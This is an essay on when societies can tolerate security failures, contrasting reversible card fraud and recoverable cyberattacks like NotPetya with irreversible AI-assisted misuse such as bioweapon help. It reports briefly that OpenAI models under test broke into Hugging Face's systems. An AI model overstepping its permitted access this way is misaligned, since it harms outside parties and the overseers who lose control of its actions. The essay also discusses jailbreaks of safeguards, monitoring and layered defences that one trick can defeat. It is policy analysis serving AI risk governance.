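# Tolerable Failure in Commercial Security and Irreversible AI Misuse

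## When can a society afford to let security fail?

Businesses spend on computer security until another dollar of protection would save less than a dollar. They repair what damage they can and accept a certain amount of residual failure, meaning the breaches or misuses that still happen despite reasonable protection, as a running cost. Developers of AI models face a similar choice. People sometimes get past the protections on these models, and most of what they obtain does little damage. But a few kinds of help, above all help with a biological weapon, might contribute to mass death. Whether the commercial approach also works for those cases depends largely on what happens after a failure.

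Suppose a thief buys some goods with a stolen card number. The cardholder or the bank's software spots an unfamiliar charge, and the bank cancels the card, refunds the money and sends a new card. The card's limit caps the loss. The bank also learns something about how this thief operates and can use that against the next thief.

Nobody can undo the deliberate release of a contagious pathogen. The first patients may seem to have an ordinary illness, and some will have travelled by the time a laboratory identifies the cause. Quarantine, drugs and vaccines may limit the outbreak, and many pathogens spread too poorly to cause a large one, but any deaths are permanent. The size of the loss depends on how the disease spreads, which even the attacker may not control.

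### Penetrate and patch, and its counterpart in AI

Software makers secure most products by a method engineers call penetrate and patch. Someone finds a hole, the maker writes a fix, customers install it, and the search starts again. Nobody proves that the program is free of holes, and for a large program such a proof would usually cost more than the program is worth. The method works tolerably well because a typical hole leads to limited damage before the fix arrives, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. Its main weakness is that an attacker may find the hole first.

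Safeguards are the measures an AI developer uses to stop misuse. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, checking identities, banning users, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Developers keep looking for jailbreaks and blocking the ones they find, much as software makers find and patch security holes. How much a jailbreak matters depends on uplift, which is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system over other available tools. A jailbreak that produces a page from a standard textbook provides almost no uplift.

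OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks from its models, lists three claims that a developer might make about malicious users: the model is robust, so they cannot extract dangerous help; monitoring will catch them in time; or only trusted people have access. Relying on monitoring means accepting that the model will sometimes help a malicious user, and assuming that someone will step in before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. That assumption is reasonable for a fraudster who needs ten thousand phishing emails, but harder to defend for a person who needs one correct answer about growing a pathogen, because a ban does not take the answer back. Even then, laboratory work takes weeks or longer, so the police could act in the meantime if someone told them.

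### Four conditions

A society can tolerate the failures its security doesn't prevent when each loss is bounded, someone notices the failure, the damage can be repaired, and people learn something from each failure before a worse one happens.

A bound on losses lets people plan. A bank that knows its worst loss per card can multiply it by the number of cards, hold a reserve and set its fees accordingly. It can also lower the limit on each card if the total is too high, but nobody sets a limit on an epidemic in this way.

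A security failure has to be noticed before anyone can repair it or learn from it. Unnoticed failures also make the record unreliable, since a defender who has counted no breaches may have had none or may have missed them all. Cardholders have a reason to check their statements for fraud. An AI developer can read prompts but cannot see what a user later does in a laboratory, and if someone else runs a copy of the model, the developer cannot see the prompts either.

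Recoverable harm is harm that people can reverse, compensate or repair without more loss than society can bear, while irreversible harm, such as mass death, is harm that no later action can undo. Harm that is repairable in principle may not be recoverable in practice, since a country might be able to rebuild its power grid but not before people froze. Backups, spare transformers and vaccine stockpiles make some otherwise irreversible harms recoverable by adding to resilience, the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm, adapt and recover.

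Learning is the condition that people most easily take for granted. In *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012), the American security writer Bruce Schneier observed that attackers tend to adopt a new technology first and society responds afterwards. Shoe scanners followed the shoe bomber, and better banknotes followed better counterfeits. A bank robber could simply buy a motorcar, while the town's police had to agree that they needed one, find the money, choose a model and train the drivers. Schneier thought society was slow to respond and even slower to respond well. But in all his examples, society survives the attack and can respond. His examples also come from fields in which small failures are common, and there is no general reason why small failures should precede large ones. Defenders against card fraud have new cases to learn from every day, while defenders against engineered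 pandemics have very few.

A risk can fail one of the conditions and still be tolerable. Nobody can make medical records secret again after a thief publishes them, yet societies tolerate hospitals that sometimes lose records because the damage to each person is limited and hospitals do a great deal of good. The problem is most serious when the harm is both irreversible and unbounded.

### Large, irreversible, and without a second chance

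Three ideas tend to run together in discussions of catastrophe, and they call for different responses.

Large harm is defined only by its size. A storm that wrecks a city may cost a hundred billion dollars, but a rich country can still rebuild the houses. Irreversible harm can be quite small. A fatal road accident is irreversible, yet societies accept many thousands of them each year while they improve cars and roads in response. A third kind of harm, most clearly human extinction, gives no second chance to learn because it destroys those who would have learned from it or leaves them too weak to use the lesson.

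A pandemic that killed ten million people would be irreversible, but most of the world would survive, and the survivors would presumably learn from it and change a good deal. "We would learn from the first one" is therefore a fair reply to the claim that such a pandemic gives humanity no second chance, but it does not answer the objection that even one is too many. Much of the case for demanding near-certainty in advance rests on that objection, which applies even when extinction is not at stake.

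### The same average, a different risk

Suppose a payment system has a million frauds a year at $100 each, for a yearly cost of $100 million. Another system has a 1% chance each year of a single $10 billion loss. Its expected yearly cost, the probability multiplied by the loss, is also $100 million. A planner who looked only at expected cost would pay the same to prevent either loss.

In practice, the two differ in how much their losses vary from year to year. If the frauds are roughly independent of each other, the yearly total hardly changes, so last year's total is a good guide to this year's. The second system costs nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a hundred times its average in the other. A firm with $1 billion in reserve can cover the fraud losses indefinitely, but the rare loss would bankrupt it. The risk from very unlikely, very large outcomes is called tail risk.

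The chance that the rare loss happens at least once follows from a short formula. If the probability in one year is p, the probability of escaping that year is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the probability of escaping N years in a row is (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one event is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each year carries an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.6% over 10 years, 39.5% over 50 years, and 63% over a century. The same calculation applies to attempts. If each attempt at some misuse has one chance in a million of succeeding, a million independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

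The formula also shows how demanding prevention becomes when even one event is unacceptable. To lower the 50-year chance from 40% to 1%, the yearly chance has to fall from one in 100 to about one in 5,000. Fifty years without an event would not confirm that this had been achieved, because that outcome is more likely than not even at one in 100. Confidence therefore has to come from an assurance-level guarantee, which is evidence, given before use, that the probability of a specified failure is below a stated and very small threshold.

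Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in several ways. The yearly chance may be uncertain. If p is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the 50-year figure drops to about 32%, because there is a 50% chance that the danger doesn't exist. The yearly chance may also drift. If it starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth of its value each year, the 50-year figure rises to about 88%. Attempts at AI misuse also resemble each other. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, thousands of people can use it and succeed at around the same time.

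OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of defence, arranged so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. Three layers that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail together one time in a million if their failures were independent, but closer to one time in a hundred if the same trick could defeat all three.

The comparison measures both losses in dollars, which makes the rare loss look easier to tolerate. Insurers can spread $10 billion across the world, and the firm's customers can eventually be paid. The example isolates the effect of concentrating a loss in one event. If the loss consists of deaths, no reserve or insurer can restore what was lost, so the two risks differ even when their average losses are equal.

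### Schneier's argument of 2013

A year after his article on attackers and defenders, Schneier wrote in *When Technology Overtakes Security* (2013) that he did not think the usual arrangement could last.

He begins by saying that security mostly works after the fact. Societies generally let people own things that can do harm and punish those who do harm with them. In his example, a country can let people own baseball bats, and arrest those who use them in a riot, only as long as it can tolerate the occasional riot. This arrangement has worked because criminals could not do enough damage to bring down their society.

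Technology then increases the damage that one person or a small group can do. As this potential damage grows, people ask for measures that stop attacks before they happen. Schneier sorts these into general surveillance, meant to find attackers early, and bans or controls on the technologies themselves. He expects both to spread and greatly reduce liberty, but still let some attackers through. They work better against amateurs than against professionals, and what takes a doctorate today will later be within a schoolchild's reach.

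The rest of the argument is the formula above in words. No prevention is perfect, and eventually everyone on the planet could attempt something terrible. As the attempt gets easier and more people can make it, the chance that somebody succeeds approaches certainty.

The remaining option is resilience, which Schneier calls the best answer available. He thinks societies can survive more than people suppose, and points to New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and New York after Hurricane Sandy. He dismisses the idea that terrorism at the time threatened the existence of the United States, where more people died in car crashes each month than died on 11 September 2001. But he doubts that resilience can do more than give societies more time, because technology keeps advancing and nobody knows how to adapt defences fast enough.

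This argument relies on trends without measurements, and its weakest step is the claim that disaster becomes almost certain over time. That claim holds only if the chance per person stays above some floor, or at least does not shrink quickly. Defences also improve, and very few people want to kill at random on a vast scale. A reader commenting on the essay as Winter objected that horse-borne raiders and Viking ships had once devastated whole societies, and that people had responded by forming larger states with bigger armies. The objection has some force, though those societies had generations to adapt and the raiders could not copy themselves.

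The earlier steps of the argument are stronger than the forecast. Relying on punishment after the fact assumes that a society can tolerate the damage, whether or not the forecast is right. People in AI policy still disagree about what to do when the damage would be intolerable, and in particular how far to rely on resilience or on restricted access (limiting who can use a dangerous capability).

### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

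OpenAI's rules include something close to this distinction. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 announcement, gives five criteria for deciding which capabilities the company will track most closely and prepare safeguards for. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable as described with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable".

An outcome meets the fifth criterion if people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or if that harm is by then "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". A released pathogen fits the second condition well, because most of the deaths come later but there may be no practical way to prevent them after the release. A cyberattack that blacked out a region could meet the first condition because it would do its harm at once, even though engineers might restore the power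 within days. The criterion therefore doesn't require harm to be irreversible. Under either condition, a response that starts after the event is too late to prevent the harm.

OpenAI sets a high threshold for severe harm, defining it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $10 billion loss in the example above would not qualify. The three areas that qualified are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which the company describes as a potentially irremediable risk. OpenAI removed political persuasion, which an earlier version of the framework had tracked, saying it did not fit the criteria.

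OpenAI's framework uses irremediability as one criterion for choosing which areas to track, but does not set a separate standard of protection for irremediable harms. For every tracked area, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company judges case by case without stating a probability. This falls well short of an assurance-level guarantee. In a footnote, OpenAI partly acknowledges that learning from failure has limits, accepting that new kinds of severe risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

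A second document complicated the framework in 2026, though the criterion seems to have survived. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower bar, and allows residual risk to be accepted in light of the scale and probability of harm. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

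Then, in July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest level of concern for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company gave the same rating to a specialised model, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement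 text by then, so the 2025 wording is the best guide to what the company means by "irremediable".

OpenAI has moved closer to asking for evidence in advance, at least for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

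## Payment card fraud: losses that are priced and reversed

Card fraud meets the conditions for tolerating failure about as well as any crime does. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the trade publication Nilson Report, puts worldwide losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, on card volume of $51.9 trillion. If the payments industry trusted almost nobody, it could stop nearly all of this fraud but would lose most of its customers.

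### One fraudulent payment

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to order a $100 pair of shoes from an online shop. The shop's payment processor sends the request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank's software has a second or two to judge whether the purchase looks normal for that cardholder. The shop may check the billing address the buyer typed against the bank's record. The bank may also text the cardholder a one-time passcode, but criminals often trick people into giving these codes away, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects data from British banks and card companies. In this case every check passes and the shop sends the shoes.

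A week later the cardholder reports the charge. The bank replaces the card, refunds the $100 and begins a chargeback, a reversal of the payment under the card network's rules. The bank recovers the $100 from the shop's processor, which recovers it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence that the real cardholder placed the order, but here it has none.

In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022), the payments writer Patrick McKenzie compares this sequence to a waterfall. US rules let a bank hold a credit card holder responsible for the first $50 of the loss, but banks almost always waive it. The rest usually passes to the shop, which treats it as a business cost like rent and salaries. Most of the process is automatic, and it almost never involves a court.

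When someone buys shoes with a stolen card, a chargeback refunds the cardholder, but the shop doesn't get the shoes back. It loses what it paid for them, plus any fee the processor charges for handling the dispute. The cardholder is spared an unexpected loss, and the shop, which expects some fraud, recovers the cost through its prices, in effect charging honest customers a few cents at a time.

How much of the loss each party bears depends on the kind of fraud and the country. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) reports that in 2023 merchants bore 49.9% of the fraud losses on debit and prepaid cards issued by large US banks, the banks bore 28.3% and cardholders bore 21.8%. Merchants bore nearly two-thirds of the losses when the buyer used a card number remotely, while banks bore about half when a thief used a lost or stolen card.

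Customers do not always get their money back, and the cardholders' share of losses had risen from below 2% in 2011. Holders of prepaid cards did worst, bearing 56.3% of the losses on those cards. In Europe, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. The share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others, possibly because national authorities disagree about when a customer has authorised a payment or been grossly negligent. British banks refund almost all cases. Even where the rules favour the customer, getting a refund can take effort. The Nilson Report's press page lists a Washington Post story of June 2026 about a victim of 1,700 scam charges who had to fight to have them removed.

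### How much fraud, and how steady

The main published rates all come to a small fraction of one per cent of spending.

| Cards covered | Fraud per 100 units of spending | Earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| UK-issued cards (UK Finance) | 5.7p in 2025 | 8.4p in 2016 |
| Cards issued in the European Economic Area (EBA and ECB) | 3.3 cents in 2024 | 2.6 to 3.4 cents in each half-year since 2022 |
| US debit and prepaid cards from large banks (Federal Reserve) | 17.6 cents in 2023 | 7.8 cents in 2011; 17.5 cents in 2021 |
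| All cards worldwide (Nilson Report) | 6.43 cents in 2024 | 6.58 cents in 2023 |

These rates are only roughly comparable. The British figure, for example, includes money that banks later recovered, and the American one covers only banks with more than $10 billion in assets and leaves out credit cards. Still, the United States seems to have more card fraud than most places. The Nilson Report attributes 26% of the world's card volume and 42% of its fraud losses to the country, or about 10 cents in losses per $100 of volume.

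The British rate fell by about a third over nine years, and its largest single-year rise in that period was 20%, in 2019. The American debit rate more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, then levelled off. It rose partly because chips made cards harder to counterfeit, so criminals moved to remote purchases, which were themselves growing quickly. But even this increase was gradual enough for banks and shops to adjust their fees, prices and checks.

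Card fraud in Britain now happens more often but takes less money each time. Card issuers recorded 1.82 million frauds in 2016 and 3.78 million in 2025, yet total losses fell slightly, from £618 million to £595 million. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. UK Finance credits passcodes and stronger customer authentication with lowering the average, even though criminals often get round them. This is a success, though about twice as many people now have to report a fraud and wait for a new card.

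### Why a shop should not aim for zero

McKenzie argues that a fraud director's proposing a target of zero fraud would be as silly as a marketing director's planning to spend nothing on marketing. Every check that stops a thief also makes buying harder for honest customers, and some of them give up. Adding a field to a checkout form, for instance, nearly always reduces the share of visitors who complete a purchase. A shop that required a handshake before each sale would defeat most international fraud gangs, but it would also lose every customer who lived too far away to visit.

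Suppose a shop receives 100,000 orders a year at $100 each, of which 200 are fraudulent. The goods in each order cost the shop $70, so it earns $30 on an honest order. On a fraudulent one it loses $90, which is the $70 of goods plus a $20 chargeback fee. The shop is considering a stricter filter that would stop half the fraud but also reject 1% of honest orders.

Stopping 100 frauds saves $9,000. Rejecting 998 honest orders loses $29,940 in profit, so the stricter filter leaves the shop $20,940 worse off, even if every rejected customer comes back. The filter turns away about ten honest people for each thief because honest people are so much more common, and classifiers on AI models have the same problem.

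The result depends on what the shop sells. With the same orders, the same filter and the same $20 fee:

| Goods | Cost of goods per order | Saved on fraud | Profit lost on honest orders | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $5 | $2,500 | $94,810 | −$92,310 |
| Shoes | $70 | $9,000 | $29,940 | −$20,940 |
| Games consoles | $95 | $11,500 | $4,990 | +$6,510 |

This agrees with McKenzie's observation that sellers of software and streaming services tolerate a lot of fraud, while sellers of consoles and expensive hardware screen their orders carefully. The shoe shop would also want the stricter filter if each fraud cost it more than about $300. The case for tolerance therefore depends on the cost of a miss, and a filter that is far too strict for shoes could be worth the expense where one miss costs millions.

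McKenzie thinks a society should also accept some cheating in tax and welfare. He cautions that companies that decide how much identity theft to allow may be spending "other people's risk budgets", because much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. This is less of a problem with shops, because chargebacks usually make the business that chooses the fraud filter pay for the fraud that gets through.

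### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, gave the same reasoning a general form in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one, so that the firm's expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z, the probability of success falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit of the spending is

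[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that enough money could bring the probability as close to zero as the firm likes. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they find that the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

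One of these families shows where the number comes from. Suppose every dollar spent removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and a firm starts with an expected loss of $1 million. After it spends z million dollars, the expected loss is e^(−kz) million, where k measures how well the spending works. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar when z = (ln k)/k. The maximum value of this expression is 1/e, which occurs when k = e.

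At that maximum, $100,000 of spending removes about 24% of the remaining risk, and the firm should spend $368,000 and accept a remaining expected loss of $368,000. If $100,000 removed 63% of the risk, the firm would need to spend only $230,000 to reduce the expected loss to $100,000. If it removed less than about 9.5%, no spending would be worthwhile. The best budget is therefore highest for moderately effective protection, since a firm needs to spend less when protection is very effective and shouldn't buy it at all when it is very weak.

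The 37% figure does not always hold under the model's original conditions. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructed functions that meet those conditions but justify spending as much as half the expected loss. The model also leaves out harm to anyone but the firm, and it treats the probability of an attack as fixed, whereas card thieves move towards whichever shop has the weakest checks.

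For irreversible harm, the model's most important assumption is that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average loss, not tail risk. That is reasonable for a bank with millions of small frauds. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from the model's scope, so it would be a mistake to cite their 37% figure as a ceiling on spending against a pandemic.

### Lampson's retroactive security

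The Gordon–Loeb model deals with how much to spend on preventing breaches. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, argued that defenders should move much of their effort to what happens after a breach. In his abstract for *Retroactive Security* (Lampson, 2013), a talk he gave several times, he calls access control a failure. Access control means deciding in advance who may do what on a computer. The audience at a conference on the foundations of computer security listened to the talk with "a fair degree of astonishment", according to a conference report also called *Retroactive Security* (2012).

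Lampson explained why in the slides for a later talk, *Perspectives on Security* (2015). Access control is meant to block actions, which stops people from doing their work. They respond by loosening the controls, usually too far, and nobody notices until there is a disaster. Lampson also thought that engineers could secure simple things very well but did not know how to secure anything complex, so seeking perfect protection was misguided. He proposed concentrating on the things that actually happen, because they are far fewer than the things that might happen.

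He took burglary and banking as his models, arguing that fear of jail stops burglars more than locks do and that the financial system relies on "undo, not on vaults". A longer version of the abstract, on an event page at Georgia Tech, proposes tracking down and punishing offenders, selectively undoing the damage that malicious software does to data, and requiring online services to respect people's ownership of their personal data. Authentication (establishing who made a request) and auditing (recording who did what) become the most important features, because nobody can punish or undo an act without a record of it. Access control remains but becomes coarser and more reliable.

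Card payments show the role of undoing damage more clearly than the role of punishment. Refunds and chargebacks work whether or not anyone catches the thief. A British police unit funded by the payments industry has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, but there were 3.78 million card frauds in 2025 alone. Other police forces pursue fraud too, and one conviction may prevent many thefts, but most card thieves probably have little reason to fear jail.

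Lampson gives no separate rule in his slides and abstracts for harm that cannot be undone. He says only that "almost any" financial transaction can be reversed, and that hardly any computer system has anything like a bank vault. His rule about personal data comes closest, since a law can still limit what companies do with a record after it has leaked. Keeping strict access control for a few simple, dangerous things and using retroactive security for the rest would be consistent with what he wrote, but he did not work out that extension.

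### What makes the losses tolerable

Bank transfers show how much reversibility matters. Fraud makes up about 0.001% of the value of European bank transfers, compared with 0.033% for cards. Yet customers bore about 85% of the fraud losses on transfers in 2024, compared with 38% on cards, according to the EBA and ECB. A customer tricked into sending a transfer has no chargeback to rely on, and banks may treat the payment as authorised. A victim of transfer fraud can therefore be worse off than a victim of card fraud, even though transfer fraud is rarer. Britain requires payment firms to reimburse many victims of such scams, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered. Reimbursement rules can thus provide some of the protection that the payment technology lacks, provided that the harm is financial.

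The limit on each card keeps the cost of a mistake small, and the bank's software often stops a thief well before that limit. Cancelling the card number ends the thief's access at once.

Total fraud losses are predictable because the individual frauds are numerous, small and mostly independent. They are not fully independent, because a single data breach can expose millions of cards. Such a breach need not cause large losses if the banks are warned in time. In 2025 UK Finance passed 2.77 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them so that the banks could act before criminals used the numbers.

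Finally, someone must be able to cover the losses. Large banks and retailers can pay for even a bad year of fraud from their ordinary income. A run of chargebacks could force a small shop to close, and its processor would then have to cover them. Processors therefore sometimes hold back part of a new shop's takings as a reserve.

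## NotPetya and other large cyberattacks: how far recovery reaches

Card frauds mostly happen independently of each other, but in June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya disabled computers at many organisations at the same time. The British and American governments said the Russian military had released it against Ukraine, which Russia denied. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) puts the number of affected computers at about 200,000 worldwide.

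Like ransomware, NotPetya scrambled victims' files and demanded a fee to restore them. But the attackers had no working way to restore the files, so paying did not help.

The attackers got in by tampering with an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by exploiting a Windows flaw that had become public in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw three months before the attack, but passwords taken from one unpatched machine could give access to patched ones. Penetrate and patch therefore gave less protection than usual, and the attackers had got in through a software update, which is the normal way to deliver fixes.

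The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but publicly put the damage only at "billions of dollars" (CNN, 2018). The usual figure of $10 billion comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed to Wired in 2018. Senator Mark Warner also said "over $10 billion" in a speech that year, which was reprinted as a foreword in *Critical Infrastructure Protection in Homeland Security* (Lewis, 2020). The total is rough and could easily be wrong by a few billion dollars. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018), but NotPetya also did great damage to foreign companies with offices there.

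### How Maersk rebuilt its network

One of these was Maersk, the Danish shipping company. It lost nearly all of its roughly 150 domain controllers, the servers that record a network's users and what each may do. Without them, staff could not rebuild the rest of the network.

Maersk had no separate backups of these servers. Each one copied its data to the others, so any of them could replace one that broke. This would have worked well after a fire in a single office, but NotPetya destroyed the copies together. Against such an attack, 150 copies gave the company little more protection than a few would have.

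The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* recounts that one controller, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had knocked it off the network just before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data to the recovery team in England. According to Andy Greenberg's reporting for Wired, nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

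Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Staff did much of the work by hand during those ten days, and freight volume fell by only about 20%. NotPetya cost Maersk roughly $300 million, or about 1% of a year's revenue.

It is hard to say how much of this recovery was luck, but luck seems to have affected the size of the loss more than whether Maersk could recover at all. Without the server in Ghana, Maersk would have had to recreate its accounts and permissions from other records, which would have taken longer and cost more. It would probably still have survived, since its ships were undamaged and its customers knew what they had sent. Even so, a company that plans to recover needs at least one copy of its essential data that an attacker cannot reach, and Maersk had one only by accident.

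### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019) that the accountants who refused to spend heavily on computer security were right. Lewis reprinted the essay as a foreword.

Odlyzko (2010) made an earlier version of the argument in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*. He imagined a Martian who arrives on Earth, reads the news and concludes that computer security is in crisis. The Martian would have concluded the same ten, twenty or thirty years earlier. Experts had predicted for decades that a giant disaster would come unless engineers rebuilt computer systems from the ground up, but no such disaster came even though engineers did not rebuild them.

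Odlyzko finds it even more telling that people neglected the easy measures. Two-factor authentication, which requires a code or a device as well as a password, was on the market in the early 1990s. His own employer adopted it and then gave it up, and most organisations decided it was too much bother for users. He asks why nothing terrible followed if security mattered as much as the experts said.

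He answers that computers belong to a physical and social world with its own defences. A criminal who steals a password usually wants money, and money passes through banks and leaves a trail for the police. Businesses long accepted signatures by fax, which anyone could forge, because a single forged signature could seldom do serious harm. The same deal would also involve phone calls, meetings and a bank transfer, which a forger would have had to fake too.

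Attackers' motives and mistakes also limit the damage. Most criminals want the system to keep working so they can go on exploiting it. Ransomware gangs even help paying victims restore their files, because future victims will pay only if they expect to get their own files back. Terrorists do want to cause harm for its own sake, but Odlyzko thinks they generally prefer bombs to blackouts because bloodshed sends a stronger message. Attackers of all kinds make mistakes that help investigators find them.

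This part of the argument does not fully explain NotPetya, whose makers wanted to cause destruction and had the resources of a state. The damage was still limited, mainly because the victims could reinstall their software and get back to work. NotPetya is therefore better evidence that recovery limits damage than many thefts by people who weren't trying to destroy anything.

### Counting the losses

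Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, has tried to total the cost of the largest cyber events. His *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) identifies 24 events since 1998 that each cost more than $800 million in today's money and had a significant number of victims. His *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes $40 billion of the losses to states. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025), also by Johansmeyer, totals the cost of four recent events and compares it with the cost of natural disasters. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* points out that there is much less information about truly extreme events.

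| Event or period | Estimated economic loss |
|---|---|
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 (American Academy of Actuaries) | about $8 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 (Senator Warner) | over $10 billion |
| Four events of 2023 and 2024 combined (Johansmeyer, 2025) | $8–10 billion |
| All cyber catastrophes, 1998 to 2024 (Johansmeyer) | about $350 billion |
| All natural disasters, 2024 alone, lower figure (Johansmeyer, 2025) | $318 billion |
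| All natural disasters, 2024 alone, higher figure (Johansmeyer, 2026) | $635.8 billion |

Johansmeyer has published both figures for natural disasters. By the lower figure, a single year of storms, floods and earthquakes cost a little less than 27 years of cyber catastrophes, and by the higher figure it cost nearly twice as much. The four recent events include the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, a faulty update from a security company, not an attack. Johansmeyer also disputes that NotPetya was the costliest attack ever, because several older computer worms seem to have cost more.

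Johansmeyer explains the gap between cyber and natural disasters mainly by reversibility. He describes how, after Hurricane Ida struck the United States in 2021, crews had to repair the power system at tens of thousands of places, often with debris in the way. A company can often restore a damaged computer system without rebuilding anything physical. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel supplier, in May 2021, the pipeline was running again in five days and the insured loss was only about $10 million, according to Small Wars Journal.

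These totals warrant some caution. Johansmeyer works in reinsurance and believes that exaggerated fears keep capital out of cyber insurance, which gives him a reason to prefer low numbers, although he is open about this. He acknowledges that his estimates for the early years are debatable. He also leaves out attacks on a single company, however large, and measures only financial losses, so a death or a stolen medical file counts only for the money it cost.

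### Does the record cover the worst case?

Trillion-dollar cyberattacks might be so rare that a few decades would probably pass without one. If the chance of such an attack is 2% a year, and the years are independent, the chance of going 27 years without one is 0.98^27, or about 58%. That chance would fall below 5% only if the yearly risk were above about 10.5%. The record therefore rules out these attacks being common, but it is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of one in 50 from one in 5,000.

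An average from the record may mislead for the same reason. In Johansmeyer's data, 2003 was the worst year, with losses of around $100 billion, and only 2000 and 2001 were on a similar scale. Those few years probably account for most of the total. When losses have this pattern, which statisticians call a fat tail, the average depends mainly on the largest events, and a short record may not include them. The security researcher Daniel Geer applies this to computer networks in *A Rubicon*, warning that organisations share risks they cannot see because they unknowingly depend on the same systems.

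Success may even add to the danger. An essay in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, argues that as disasters become rarer, people assume they are safe and rely on the internet more, so the next disaster does more damage. Maersk kept its freight moving with manual work, which required staff who knew how to manage without the network. As those people retire, the same attack might do more damage.

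The future may also differ from the past because computers now control more of the physical world. In response to Odlyzko's essay, Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, accepted that the world had coped so far but worried that automation and physically capable machines would make computer security "a matter of life and death". Attackers may improve too, for instance with help from AI.

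In the conclusion to his essay, excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019), Odlyzko says that at least one "digital Pearl Harbor" will almost surely happen. He argues that because nobody knows how to build secure complex systems, people can affect only how often such events occur and how bad they are. He says they should compare the money spent on this effort with what they could spend on other dangers.

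Odlyzko also distinguishes ordinary breaches from giant ones. A business can weigh the cost of ordinary breaches against the cost of preventing them, much as the Gordon–Loeb model recommends. He says this method does not suit giant breaches, and that only general resilience can reduce the damage from them. His example is the solar storm of 1859, which knocked out telegraphs across the world. A repeat is bound to come eventually and could do trillions of dollars in damage to power grids, so a country has to prepare for a long blackout whether or not hackers ever cause one.

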